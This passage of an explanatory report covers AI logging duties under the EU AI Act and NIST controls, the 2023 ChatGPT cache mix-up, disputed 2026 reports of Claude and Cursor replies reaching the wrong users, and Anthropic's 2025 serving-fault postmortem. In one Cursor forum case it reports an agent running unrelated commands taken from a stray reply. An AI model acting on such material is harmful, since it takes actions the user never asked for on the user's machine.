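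This article covers silent faults even when no attacker is involved. If a CV-screening tool had run on the faulty vLLM code described earlier, its accuracy could have fallen far below the figure in its instructions while every request appeared to succeed. Only logged outputs or regular output tests would have revealed the drop.

Article 15 does not mention logs, however, and neither Article 12 nor the retention rules require them to be tamper-evident. The duty to resist outsiders does not clearly cover an administrator who edits an entry to hide a mistake, because the administrator is an insider and the edit leaves the system's output unchanged.

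### When the duties begin

These duties apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. Many guides still give the original date for Annex III systems, 2 August 2026, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed six days before the deadline. The regulation delays Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 12 and 15 (Section 2) and Articles 19 and 26 (Section 3). Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance and to national authorities that were not yet in place.

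If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. This exemption also covers later units of the same type and model, as long as one unit was sold before that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

A vendor could therefore launch a CV-screening tool in November 2027 and sell it to private employers for years without the logs that Article 12 requires. Disputes about what counts as a significant change seem likely. Replacing the model behind the tool would probably count as one, but it is less clear whether rewording its system prompt would. A vendor that relies on the exemption would still be wise to record every change, because it may have to show that the design stayed the same.

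A high-risk system that complies with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on products with digital components, can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. It must still meet the article's accuracy and robustness requirements.

### Turning purposes into fields

Two papers from November 2026 try to make Article 12 usable. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) draws on work with software and compliance staff at a bank. It converts Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's annex on technical documentation into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for makers of recruitment tools.

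One logging question is which outputs or patterns the provider treats as signs of a risk. The paper's examples are a tool that systematically rejects applicants from certain linguistic backgrounds and an unexpected shift in the rankings. As evidence, a provider might supply bias tests, automatic alerts that go off when a fairness measure crosses a limit, and logs of inputs, outputs and metadata. A question under Article 15 concerns faults in outside systems, such as an API outage or an updated model that behaves differently. The evidence the paper suggests for this includes version control, a fallback and monitoring for unusual outputs.

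This method starts with the possible harm and works back to the log, which suits an article built around purposes. A provider worried about language bias will realise it must record the language of each CV, which a general list is unlikely to include. But the method includes no standard for judging which answers to its questions are good enough, and Punzi and colleagues leave empirical testing to future work.

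Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ComplianceAtlas*, start with the ways in which logging falls short. They define five gaps:

| Gap | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Event coverage | The log omits required kinds of event |
| Structure | Entries lack required fields or have no link to the matching input and output |
| Retention | The company keeps logs for less than six months |
| Automatic capture | Staff log events by hand, or the system logs only a sample |
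| Traceability | Entries do not identify the system version, so nobody can reproduce the result |

The paper treats six fields as mandatory: the system's identifier, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identifier and any risk flags. Article 12 contains no such list. The six fields are a sensible interpretation, but a provider that left out risk flags would not necessarily break the law.

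Driouich and colleagues built software that looks for gaps in companies' answers to compliance questionnaires. They tested it on 41 answers about nine AI systems, in which two experts had identified 37 gaps, not all of them in logging. The software scored 0.83 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed gaps and false alarms, while the best alternative scored 0.53. It scored 1 on retention because it only had to compare the stated period with six months. That check would also pass a company that keeps logs for six months when its system needs a longer period. The software checks only descriptions of logs, so it cannot detect when a company describes them wrongly.

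### A CV-screening tool that calls an outside model

Suppose a supermarket chain screens job applicants in March 2028 with a tool that a software vendor launched that January. The tool extracts the text of each CV and sends it to a language model run by a third company, which returns a score from 0 to 100. Applicants who score 60 or more go on a shortlist for a recruiter. The chain is the deployer and the vendor is the provider of the high-risk system. The third company only supplies the model.

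The next table gives one interpretation of what Article 12 would require here, based on both papers and the researchers' field lists in the previous section.

| Event | What to record | Purpose under Article 12 | Who can keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV arrives | Application number, time, language, hash of the file and a pointer to it | Identifying risks | Vendor |
| Text extraction | Software version, pages read, fields extracted, warnings | Identifying risks | Vendor |
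| Request to the model | Time, request identifier, prompt version, settings, model requested, retries, any switch to a backup model | Identifying risks and modifications | Vendor |
| Model runs | Exact model version, serving software, server | Identifying modifications | Model supplier |
| Score | Full response, score, rule that turned one into the other | Provider's monitoring | Vendor |
| Shortlist | Cut-off, rank, number of applicants | Deployer's monitoring | Vendor and chain |
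| Recruiter's review | Reviewer, time, what the screen displayed, decision, reason for any override | Deployer's monitoring | Chain |
| Change to the tool | Old and new versions, test results, approver | Identifying modifications | Vendor |
| Regular check | Share of applicants shortlisted in each language group, alert limit, result | Identifying risks; provider's monitoring | Vendor and chain |

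Applicant 3307 has nine years of warehouse experience but scores 41, and the recruiter never sees the application. The text extraction log shows that version 5 of the software found no work history. The vendor runs the stored CV, which has two columns, through version 4. Version 4 finds the nine years, and the model's score rises to 78. Several repeats give similar scores, so chance variation in the model is unlikely to explain the difference.

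The model's score was reasonable for the text it received. The fault came from an update to the extraction software on 1 March, and every request since then had returned a normal-looking score. Because the log holds more than the time, the score and the word "success", the vendor can now search it for other CVs with an empty work history and ask the chain to reconsider those applicants.

A different fault would be harder to trace. Suppose the extraction worked properly, but scores for CVs in Polish fell by 15 points overnight. The vendor's log shows no change to the prompt or settings, so the model is the suspected cause. The log records the model name the vendor requested, but the supplier may have started serving a new version under that name. Only the supplier's records can show whether it did. Article 19 does not clearly cover those records, because it applies to logs that the provider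 of the high-risk system controls.

According to Punzi and colleagues, the vendor can count on receiving little information from the model's supplier. The Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give detailed technical documentation to regulators, but only a high-level version to companies that build on the models. The EU's code of practice for these suppliers is voluntary and adds little for such companies. Trade secrecy can restrict disclosure further.

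A contract can fill much of the gap. Article 25(4), in its 2026 wording, requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts, including AI models. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, and breaches of this rule can now lead to fines. The vendor could ask for a fixed model version, notice of changes, and records kept for an agreed period and matched to its own request identifiers. Punzi and colleagues, discussing the unequal bargaining power of the two sides, suggest that a small vendor may struggle to get all of this from a large model company.

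The retention period also affects whether the chain can answer complaints from applicants. The chain has to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, and Article 86 of the Act gives them a right to an explanation. If the vendor and the chain delete the March logs after six months, an applicant who complains in October will get no useful answer. Keeping the logs for a year would probably suit recruitment better, although data protection law limits how long the vendor and the chain can keep the CVs.

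### NIST's audit controls

SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, gives more detail than the Act on what a record should contain. US federal agencies already have to apply it, and other organisations can choose to. Its control *AU-3 Content of Audit Records* requires each record to establish the same six things as the related standard SP 800-171, described earlier, including the type of event and the identity of those involved. The US Department of Education (2025), for example, applies this control to systems at every impact level.

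The catalogue also covers protecting logs, which the AI Act's logging articles leave out. Under *AU-9 Protection of Audit Information*, an organisation must protect its logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and alert designated staff when it detects any of these. A hash chain with an outside anchor would be one way to detect tampering.

The Act is stricter about retention. It generally requires EU deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. *AU-11 Audit Record Retention* lets each organisation set its own period, provided that the period supports later investigations and meets any legal requirements. A private company that adopts the catalogue voluntarily and has no legal retention period to meet could therefore choose three months.

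NIST designed AU-3 for information systems in general, and an entry can satisfy it without helping much with a silent fault. When vLLM priced the $29 sandwich order at $100, a record with the time, the server, the user and the outcome "success" would have met all six requirements. Open Security Architecture, a site that reproduces the controls, lists two optional additions to AU-3. One lets an organisation add fields, which could include the model version, prompt version and settings. The other limits the personal information in audit records to items that a privacy assessment has identified.

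NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI through overlays, selections of controls adjusted to a particular kind of system. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, covers five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. The project got its current name on 20 October 2026, after an executive order required US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The most recent overlay document on the page is an outline from January.

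That outline, by NIST (2026), uses candidate recruitment as one of its two examples. In this example, a predictive model scans CVs, estimates each candidate's chances of success and learns from later interviews and hires. NIST proposes to include event logging, review of audit records and change control, among other controls. AU-3, AU-9 and AU-11 are not on the list, which NIST describes as incomplete. NIST assumes that organisations already apply the standard controls for moderate-impact systems, which include all three.

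NIST planned to publish the first full drafts of the overlays by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow. The project page lists none of these drafts, so the overlays do not yet specify which AI-specific fields a recruiter should log. The volume on generative AI would probably apply to the supermarket's tool as well, because the tool relies on a language model.

### Logging standards in draft

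More detailed requirements should come from ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)*, it covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model, which is a shared structure for describing logged events. Companies are meant to use the standard with a risk management system, so they will still have to decide which events matter for their own product.

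Voting on an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970 closed on 11 February 2026, according to *ISO/IEC DIS 24970*, a page from Serbia's standards institute, ISS. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the standard had reached the final draft stage by June, and StandICT.eu also lists it at that stage. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 as the forecast publication date for the European edition.

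A separate European draft, prEN 18229-1, connects this technical work to the Act. According to VDE, a German electrical engineering association, the draft covers how to use risk management to choose which events to log, which events deployers need for monitoring, what the instructions should contain, and the special rules for biometric identification. It refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for further guidance.

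Of the two standards, only the European one is intended to create a presumption of conformity, according to Smith. This means authorities presume that a company following it complies with the matching parts of the Act. The presumption applies only after the EU publishes a reference to the standard in its Official Journal.

According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, the draft went out for public comment on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after the due date, and publication is forecast for 30 May 2027. If there are no more delays, companies will have about six months to adjust their logs before the duties begin for Annex III systems. Until the standard is published, they have to work from drafts that may still change.

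### Open duties or fixed fields

The argument for open-ended duties is that high-risk systems differ widely. A medical device, a border control system and a CV-screening tool have few events in common, and a list long enough for all of them would make each one log useless entries, some containing personal data that nobody needed to collect. Lists also go out of date quickly, and they can have gaps from the start, like the draft standard for agent identity that Zhao examined.

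EU legislators used a similar argument in 2026 when they dropped a planned compulsory template for post-market monitoring plans. They wanted providers to be able to fit monitoring to their own organisations. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

Supporters of fixed fields can reply that a company chooses what to log before it knows what will go wrong, and cannot later record what it left out. It also has a reason to log whatever costs least. A named field is easier for an authority to check and for a small vendor to demand from a model supplier. The six-month minimum is the only number in the logging rules, and it is the part that Driouich and colleagues' software could check perfectly. The list for biometric identification shows that legislators can agree on fields when the use is narrow enough.

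Because the Act states its duties in general terms, it also depends on standards to supply the details. When the standards were late, the duties for Annex III systems were delayed by 16 months. A short list of compulsory requirements would have given companies something to build in the meantime.

It is probably best to log a small fixed set of fields for every high-risk system and choose the rest according to risk. The fixed set could consist of the time, a reference to the input, the output, the person who reviewed it, and the version of each component that helped produce it. Neither Article 12 nor AU-3 expressly requires versions, but they are worth recording because they are hard to establish months later, especially when another company runs the model.

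## Data returned to the wrong user: ChatGPT in 2023 and reports about Claude in 2026

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users found the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history. Users began reporting it the same day, according to Paganini (2023), in *OpenAI*, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline. Two days later its chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed a bug in an open-source library and wrote that a small percentage of users had been able to see such titles. By the end of the week OpenAI had published a technical account disclosing that the bug might also have exposed payment details. The bug was in the ordinary web software that fetched stored account data, not in the language model.

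### How a cancelled request put the queue out of order

ChatGPT's servers kept copies of user information in Redis, a program that holds data in memory so that a server doesn't have to query its main database for every request. They communicated with Redis through the redis-py library, which maintains a pool of open connections. A request takes a connection from the pool, and another request can use the same connection after the first has finished.

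Each connection behaved like two queues, one for requests and one for replies. The server added a request to the first, took the next reply from the second, and returned the connection to the pool. This worked as long as the server collected the reply to every request. If it cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, that reply stayed in the queue.

Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, open their account pages one after the other, and Ana closes hers before it loads.

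| Step | Event on the shared connection | Requests waiting | Replies waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Server asks Redis for Ana's details | Ana's | None |
| 2 | Server cancels Ana's request, and the connection returns to the pool | Ana's | None |
| 3 | Redis answers Ana's request | None | Ana's |
| 4 | Server uses the connection to ask for Ben's details | Ben's | Ana's |
| 5 | Server takes the next reply and shows it to Ben | Ben's | None |
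| 6 | Redis answers Ben's request | None | Ben's |

At step 5, Ben sees Ana's details. After step 6, Ben's details are left on the connection for its next user, so a single cancellation could in principle affect a series of users until the connection closes.

Most of the misdirected replies never appeared on anyone's screen. If Ben's page needed a list of chat titles and received a payment record, the server reported an error because the data was the wrong type, and Ben had to try again. The harm came from the occasional replies in which the leftover data happened to be the expected type, because these looked valid and caused no error.

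At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that unintentionally caused a surge of cancelled requests. Because of the bug in the library, each connection then had a small chance of returning the wrong data. A reviewer could easily have approved the change, because the faulty code was in someone else's library.

### What OpenAI found and changed

Payment details were at risk from 1 a.m. to 10 a.m. that day. OpenAI's system sent some subscribers' confirmation emails, which included their card type and last four digits, to the wrong people. Anyone who opened the subscription management page might have seen another person's name, email address, payment address and card expiry date. Neither the emails nor the page showed full card numbers.

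The bug may have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the paid ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during those nine hours. *AI API security* (2026), an article from the browser security vendor cside, leaves out the time window, which makes the group sound larger. The percentage covers everyone whose details could have been visible. OpenAI believed that the number whose details someone else actually saw was extremely low, but gave no absolute figure. It added that the first message of a new conversation might have appeared in another user's history if both users were active at about the same time.

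OpenAI then ran an automated search of its logs to check that messages were available only to the right users, and combined several sources of data to identify the people it had to notify. Having to combine sources suggests that no single record identified both the owner of a reply and the person who received it. OpenAI couldn't rule out that a few emails had gone to the wrong people before 20 March, though it hadn't confirmed any cases.

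OpenAI helped fix the library and added a check that data returned by the cache belongs to the user who requested it. With that check, the server would have detected at step 5 that the reply belonged to Ana and refused to show it to Ben. Closing the connection then would also have kept Ben's details from the next user. OpenAI also improved its logging to detect further mix-ups and confirm that they had stopped, and enlarged its Redis system to reduce connection errors under extreme load.

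### Mix-ups inside a cache

The standard name for this type of weakness in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* is "Exposure of Data Element to Wrong Session". One example there, from 2025, is a flaw in the web framework Quarkus that could leak details between simultaneous requests.

A cache can also send one customer's data to another when every connection works properly. It stores each answer under a key, and any two requests with the same key receive the same answer. In April 2026, GCVE listed a fault of this kind in Fiber, another web framework. Fiber's default key left out the part of the web address that specifies which record is requested, so requests for two different records could return the same answer.

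tianpan.co's *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026) recommends that AI products include the customer's identifier in every cache key. It also recommends checking every layer that caches data, including any that a framework added without the developer's knowledge. Gateways with their own caches need the same precaution, as does an assistant's long-term memory. For memory, the article advises separating stored facts by authenticated user, not by session or workspace, since several people may share a workspace.

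### What Anthropic confirmed about 5 June 2026

Three years after the ChatGPT fault, some users of Claude's API suspected a similar one. Requests to several Claude models began to fail at 15:08 UTC on 5 June 2026. Anthropic posted its first notice at 15:19, according to IsDown's copy of Anthropic's status updates, *Elevated errors on many Claude models* (2026). Pingoru's copy, also titled *Elevated errors on many Claude models* (2026), lists the Claude website, the API, Claude Code and Claude Cowork as affected.

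Anthropic's final report listed five models and said they had fully recovered by 18:27 UTC, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption* (2026). It reported no exposure of customer data. Anthropic does not appear to have published a cause, or any finding on whether replies went to the wrong customers. TechRound (2026) wrote that the company was investigating the claim of a leak, but gave no source.

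The live updates were unreliable on some details. At 15:43, Anthropic announced that only Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 still had problems, but in its final timeline, Sonnet 4.6 recovered at 16:23 and Opus 4.5 at 17:29. Engineers write these notices during an outage, so their wording, including the lack of any mention of a leak, is weak evidence of what happened.

The phrase "elevated errors" doesn't help much either. Anthropic used it again for an outage on 16 June, reporting in *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) that the error rate for all Sonnet and Opus models had reached about 10%. Such rates normally count failed requests, so they would miss a silent fault such as a reply sent to the wrong customer. Anthropic's announcement on 5 June that success rates had returned to normal was good news about the earlier outage, but it had little bearing on the suspected leak.

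### What users saw and what they inferred

Users reported that some API calls had returned text unrelated to their prompts. According to cside, several of them had carefully checked their own software before blaming Anthropic. In *突发！Claude大面积宕机，用户竟收到“别人的对话”* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 described a widely shared screenshot of Claude writing an unrequested article about sport in Colombia. Moritz Wallawitsch, whom TechRound describes as an AI expert at RogoAI, posted that the API was "leaking customer data".

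These reports are reasonable evidence that some people received irrelevant text, but much weaker evidence that the text came from other customers. No published account includes a customer who recognised the article about Colombia as the answer to their own request. That recognition would have been far more convincing than the screenshot.

cside called the leak unconfirmed, yet declined to reproduce the screenshots because they contained "another customer's prompt and output". That reason takes the leak for granted. Its comparison with the ChatGPT fault is plausible, since an overloaded service tends to produce timeouts and cancelled requests, and cancelled requests were what set off the bug in 2023. But the comparison shows only that a leak was possible. The model could also have invented the text, perhaps after receiving an incomplete prompt, or a customer's own software could have mixed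 up two replies.

A month later, someone raised a similar suspicion on GitHub, a code-sharing site, reporting possible leakage between Claude Code sessions. Cosmic (2026) noted on 4 July that Anthropic had not yet clarified the matter.

### Similar disputes at Cursor and Google

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has had several disputes of this kind with its users. In a 2026 forum thread, *Cross-session content leakage*, a Windows user had asked about a serial port. The reply contained file paths from a Mac, output from an unfamiliar project, and unrelated commands, some of which the agent then ran. Cursor's staff answered that the model had made the material up. When the user was not persuaded, staff traced the request by its identifier and found that the session had run on one host, under one user, with no other sessions mixed in. They admitted that an invented answer and a real leak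 look the same to the user.

The trace is good evidence, at least for the systems it covered. If a different company ran the model, a mix-up on that company's servers might not appear in it. The fact that every unfamiliar file path produced an error is not evidence against a leak, because the agent was searching the user's own computer, where a stranger's files would have been missing anyway. The staff had argued that leaked paths would have led to real files.

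In *Foreign code in agent response*, another thread, an answer about a web form changed halfway through into a tutorial for a finance application. Staff checked the logs and found that the whole chat belonged to the user's account. That finding doesn't rule out a mix-up. In the ChatGPT example, a log could correctly list Ben's request under Ben's account even though the reply contained Ana's details. To rule out a mix-up, the log would also have to identify the request that produced the reply.

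A third case began in July 2026, when an agent working on a Linux project started looking for files from a Chinese-language project on someone's Mac. The user, canardleteer, reported this in *Cross-tenant / cross-user session bleed*. Cursor's staff said that no leak had occurred, but they did not yet have the conversation identifier. The user later supplied identifiers and a list of the tool calls, and staff opened a ticket, but the thread contains no result. Staff may have been right, since models can invent very specific names and paths, but a user has little reason to accept a conclusion reached before the investigation.

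Customers can use their own records to narrow down the possible explanations. A user of Google's Gemini API did this in *generateContent with responseSchema returns content from a different, unrelated prior request*, a report from July 2026. The user had requested two profiles of the same preferred share, almost two hours apart and with different research notes. The second reply gave the price as $14.23, the figure in the first set of notes, although the figure in the second set was $14.26. Twenty of the 24 fields in the second reply were identical to those in the first.

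The user's logs confirmed that the second prompt did not contain the old price. The two replies had different identifiers, and the model had used 6,855 tokens of reasoning for one and 4,982 for the other, so Google probably had not resent a stored reply. The user had also checked that caching was off in the software between the application and Google. The user could not investigate further because only Google could examine its own servers. Both requests came from the same customer, so the report isn't evidence of a leak between customers. The user now checks whether some of the figures in each prompt appear in the reply and flags the reply if they don't. Other deployers could adopt this check, which may catch a wrong reply even when nobody knows the cause.

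### A record that could settle the matter

A trace identifier like the ferry company's T-4821 could settle such a dispute if the provider tied it to the customer's verified login and attached it to the reply as soon as the model produced it. Before passing the reply on, each component should compare its identifier with the waiting request's and record both identifiers and the result. The same applies when data leaves a cache, where the data's owner must match the customer who asked for it. Data that customers are meant to share, such as a public help page, needs an explicit label.

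The identifier must stay attached to the data. If a component instead labels each reply with whichever request is waiting, it will label Ana's details as Ben's, and every later check will pass. The provider can detect this by hashing the reply to each request on the model's server and again when it leaves the provider's systems, then comparing the two hashes.

Suppose the ferry company's clerk asks to move a booking and receives the article about sport in Colombia. The records could distinguish between several explanations:

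| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| The clerk received another customer's reply | The identifiers differ at a hand-over, or the text that left the provider differs from the text the model produced for the clerk |
| The model received another customer's prompt | The input on the model's server differs from the prompt the application sent |
| The model used another customer's cached results | The owner of the cache entry is not the ferry company |
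| The ferry company's software mixed up two replies | The text on the clerk's screen differs from the text the provider sent for that request |
| The model invented the article | Identifiers, cache owner, input and output all match |

The final row depends on complete records, because a missing check could hide one of the other faults.

VPN Central advises customers to keep the model name, status code, request identifier and time of each call, which can make the search easier. cside also recommends that companies handling regulated data use contracts under which the provider stores no customer text. Such a contract reduces what a provider could later leak from storage, but it can't prevent two replies from being swapped on their way back.

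With records like these, Anthropic could state how many replies sent between 15:08 and 18:27 UTC on 5 June had mismatched identifiers, without publishing any customer's text. If it did not keep them, even its own engineers may be unable to find out where the article about Colombia came from.

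## Three serving faults that degraded Claude, August to September 2025

Anthropic has explained an earlier set of faults in far more detail. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had gotten worse. On 17 September, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributed the decline to three separate faults in the serving layer, which overlapped for about ten days.

Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium processors, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach it through Anthropic's apps and API or through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic wants answers to be equally good on all of them, so it has to check each change on several combinations of hardware and settings.

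| Fault | Claude models | Start | End on Anthropic's own services | Highest published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router sent short requests to servers for long ones | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | Fix began on 4 September and was complete by 16 September | 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in one hour |
| Misconfiguration produced stray characters | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 28 August for Opus, 2 September for Sonnet 4 | None |
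| Compiler bug could drop the likeliest token | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | None |

### The routing error

A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once. In August 2025, Anthropic was preparing to offer Sonnet 4 with a window of one million tokens and had set up separate servers for it. On 5 August, its router began sending some ordinary, short requests to those servers by mistake, affecting about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests.

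On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. The misrouted share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. A reviewer would have had little reason to object to the change, because the underlying fault was elsewhere, as it was with the server change that set off the ChatGPT mix-up in 2023.

Misrouting affected a much smaller share of requests on the cloud services. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Vertex AI.

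### Why 30% of Claude Code users met it

About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. That seems hard to square with 0.8% of requests, but small risks add up over many messages. If each message has a chance *p* of going astray, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* messages does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

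With p = 0.008 and n = 45, this gives 1 − 0.992⁴⁵, or about 30%. A programmer can easily send 45 messages in a few days.

However, Anthropic describes its routing as "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had answered a request, the same server was likely to answer the follow-ups. Messages were therefore not routed independently. The next table shows how sticky routing affects a hypothetical group of users who each send 45 messages, with 0.8% of all messages misrouted.

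| When the router picks a server | Users affected | Misrouted messages per affected user |
|---|---|---|
| For every message | 30% | 1.2 |
| Once for each of three 15-message sessions | 2.4% | 15 |
| Once for all 45 messages | 0.8% | 45 |

Stickiness therefore leaves most users unaffected but degrades whole sessions for a few. It also makes the 30% figure harder to explain, since at a rate of 0.8% a user would need about 45 separate sessions, not 45 messages, to reach that risk. The increase in the rate after 29 August probably explains much of the difference. At the peak of 16%, a user who started two sessions would have a 29% chance of at least one bad one. That rate lasted only an hour, but many Claude Code users start several sessions a day.

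Anthropic did not publish the average share over the whole period or the number of misrouted messages per user, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 30% got one poor answer and how many lost hours of work. Stickiness helps explain why the complaints seemed contradictory, since one programmer could get bad answers all day while a colleague with the same subscription noticed nothing.

### Stray Thai and Chinese characters

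On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to the TPU servers behind its API. A speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Some people who asked a question in English got an answer with a Thai greeting in the middle, and others got code with obvious syntax errors.

Anthropic had already told customers about a similar problem. According to its notice of 29 August, preserved in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), a rollout of its "inference stack", the software that runs the model, had degraded Opus 4.1 from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 UTC on 28 August. Engineers had restored the old software for Opus 4.1 and were still restoring it for Opus 4.

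The models and dates nearly match those of the misconfiguration, so the notice probably describes the same fault. If it does, Anthropic dealt with the fault in Opus 4.1 five days before doing so in Sonnet 4. A change record listing every model that received the new software would have led engineers to check Sonnet 4 as well.

### How the likeliest token could vanish

The compiler bug affected token selection, where the serving software discards unlikely tokens before drawing one at random. Under the top-p setting, it ranks the tokens by probability, adds up the probabilities from the top until the total reaches a threshold, and discards the rest. Anthropic typically sets the threshold at 0.99 or 0.999.

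Suppose the ferry company's assistant has written "Your booking is now for" and is about to generate the next token. The probabilities are invented, and the threshold is 0.99.

| Next token | Model's probability | Running total | Chance after top-p | Chance if "Friday" is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.7% | 0% |
| Saturday | 5.0% | 95.0% | 5.0% | 54% |
| Thursday | 3.0% | 98.0% | 3.0% | 33% |
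| Monday | 1.2% | 99.2% | 1.2% | 13% |
| purple | 0.8% | 100.0% | 0% | 0% |

Normally, the software keeps the first four tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%. If a bug removes "Friday" from the list and the software rescales the other three, the clerk will read a fluent sentence with the wrong day in it, even though the model had given the right day a much higher probability.

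A full ranking takes time because a model has very many possible tokens, and Claude's probabilities are spread over many chips. Anthropic therefore used an approximate top-k operation, a faster way to find the *k* most likely tokens. One published method for TPUs divides the tokens into groups, keeps the most likely token in each group and ranks only those. This method always keeps the most likely token overall, here "Friday", but it loses "Thursday" if both are in the same group. JAX, a programming library used with TPUs, includes an operation of this kind with a default recall target of 0.95, meaning it should find 95% of the true top *k* on average.

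The approximation is supposed to make mistakes only among unlikely tokens, where they do little harm. But XLA, the compiler that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for TPUs, had a bug that made the approximation return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. It could then drop the most likely token.

Karvonen and colleagues conflate the misconfiguration with the compiler bug in their summary of the case, and attribute the Thai and Chinese characters to the missing top token. According to Anthropic, the misconfiguration caused those characters. It made the probabilities themselves wrong, whereas the compiler bug could cause the wrong token to be selected even when the probabilities were right.

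### The workaround that hid the bug

Anthropic's engineers had already noticed in December 2024 that the TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, a setting at which the software should always choose that token. They added a workaround for this case.

They later identified the cause as a mismatch between two number formats. Claude computes its probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler may convert some operations to 32 bits because the chip runs 32-bit operations faster. In a simplified example, one part of the calculation might store the probability of "Friday" as 0.9000 while another stores it as 0.8984, the nearest 16-bit value. If the software keeps only tokens that reach the maximum of 0.9000, it discards "Friday" when it checks the 0.8984 value. Two steps can therefore give different results for which token is most likely.

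On 26 August 2025, Anthropic deployed new sampling code that fixed the mismatch. The engineers removed the workaround at the same time because they believed they had fixed the problem it addressed. However, the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the top-k operation that could drop the most likely token too.

The bug was hard to diagnose because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

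InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a software engineer who criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. His criticism of the test program that Anthropic published is fair, because the program only prints its results and a person has to notice that they are wrong. But one program does not prove that Anthropic had no unit tests, and an ordinary unit test might have missed the bug, given how it behaved. A better safeguard would have been to record why the workaround existed and, before removing it, to check for missing top tokens on real TPUs at many batch sizes.

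### Evidence that the model was sound

Anthropic blames the degradation on "infrastructure bugs alone" and says it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The technical evidence for the first claim varies by fault.

The evidence is strongest for the compiler bug. Anthropic's engineers wrote a short program that isolates the approximate top-k step, which runs after the model has computed its probabilities. The program gives correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on TPUs, and Anthropic passed it to the engineers who developed the algorithm. This proves that the bug exists, but not that it degraded a particular model's answers. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, it relied on user reports that were consistent with the bug. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 despite a long investigation, and restored the old code there as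 a precaution.

Differences between platforms also suggest that the faults were in the serving layer. Neither the misconfiguration nor the compiler bug affected Bedrock or Vertex AI. If Anthropic had changed Claude's weights for everyone, answers should have become worse there too. However, the figures are Anthropic's own, and a company could in principle run different weights on different services.

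The rollbacks are also useful evidence. If the stray characters stop after engineers restore the old serving software without changing the weights, the software was very probably at fault. But Anthropic published no error rates from before and after its rollbacks. It also made three repairs between 2 and 4 September, so a fall in complaints that week could not be attributed to any one repair.

Anthropic's explanation of the routing error has the largest gap, because it omits why servers configured for a million-token context gave worse answers to short requests. Those servers may have run the same weights with unsuitable settings, or a separately trained version of Sonnet 4. In the second case, some customers would have received different weights, even though the ordinary model had not changed. The router would still have been at fault, but it would be less accurate to say that those customers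 used "the same model".

The claim about demand rests on Anthropic's word. One user's blog post, *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), suggested that the company had degraded Claude on purpose to manage load. It cited tighter usage limits on Claude Code that took effect on 28 August, but their timing is weak evidence of intent. The post also demanded change logs, routing percentages and exact rollout times, which would have been better evidence for either side. The postmortem contains some percentages and dates but no change logs.

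### What outsiders could have measured

Customers can detect some changes without the provider's help. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months. They requested one token and the probabilities of the most likely tokens, then looked for shifts in the average probabilities. They found 37 suspected changes. A year of hourly checks on one service would cost about $0.14, compared with $332 for a small benchmark.

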